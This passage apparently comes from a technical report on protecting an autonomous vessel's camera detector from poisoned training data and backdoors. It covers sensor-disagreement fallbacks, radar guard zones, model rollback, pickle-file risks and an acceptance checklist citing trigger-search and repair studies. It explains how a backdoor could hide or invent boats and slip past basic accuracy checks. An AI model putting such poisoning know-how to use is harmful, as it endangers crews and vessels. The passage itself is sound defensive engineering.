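The ship needs a prepared response for when its sensors disagree. The safest is to drop the doubtful label and treat the contact as an unknown vessel. The ship then leaves the widest passing distance it would give any class and alerts the operator, so a pirate gains nothing from a poisoned "ferry" label.

Losing the satellite link requires further safeguards. The Bauza's loiter mode, which stops the vessel if the camera shows an object, depends on the model that may contain poison. A backdoor that hides boats would keep the vessel moving towards one, while a backdoor that makes the model detect boats that aren't there could keep it stopped until the link returned. A radar guard zone, which triggers on any echo inside a set distance, would remove the first problem. Stopping isn't always safe, because a vessel drifting in a narrow channel is a hazard, so the response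 has to depend on where the ship is.

Rollback, which returns the fleet to an earlier model, is faster than retraining, but the earlier model must predate the poison. The provenance record shows when a suspect clip entered the dataset, and every model trained after that date is also suspect. If the fault came with the public starting weights, all the developer's models may share it, in which case rollback does not remove it. The developer should also withdraw any training labels that the faulty model suggested.

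An old model file also needs protection. Walter and colleagues note in their assessment of the Bauza that files in Python's common "pickle" format can run arbitrary code when loaded. They mention a safer format, Safetensors, and a scanner for existing files. A signed hash shows that nobody has replaced the stored model. Rehearsing the switch back to an old model on one vessel is also worthwhile, because a two-year-old model may not work with the current camera or software.

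### Acceptance checklist

| Before accepting the model, ask for | Evidence the developer should hand over | Research behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Training that limits single samples | Scores for every class with and without the protective settings | Borgnia, Hong, Geiping and their colleagues, all on classifiers |
| Sound results in every class | Recall and precision on trusted footage, with the number of different craft and clips | Catches crude poisoning, but Liu and colleagues' backdoors mostly pass |
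| A search for triggers | Mask sizes for each label, next to those of a clean model | Neural Cleanse and *Django* |
| Trials with strange panels, flags and sails | A log of paired runs, with and without the panel, for two separately trained detectors | The Plymouth backdoor trial and Reifschneider's patches |
| Proof that any repair worked | Attack success before and after, plus clean accuracy | Goel, Pawelczyk and their colleagues, on repairs that failed |
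| A check that doesn't use the camera | Detection and false-alarm rates from this ship's own radar, including boats mislabelled as ferries | Walter and colleagues, and Reifschneider; neither study used a poisoned model |
| A fallback that works with a faulty camera model | Records of drills in which the camera misses a boat, invents one or misnames one, with the link down | The Bauza's loiter mode shows the weakness |
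| A way back | A signed earlier model, the dataset version behind it and the time a practice rollback took | Ordinary engineering practice |
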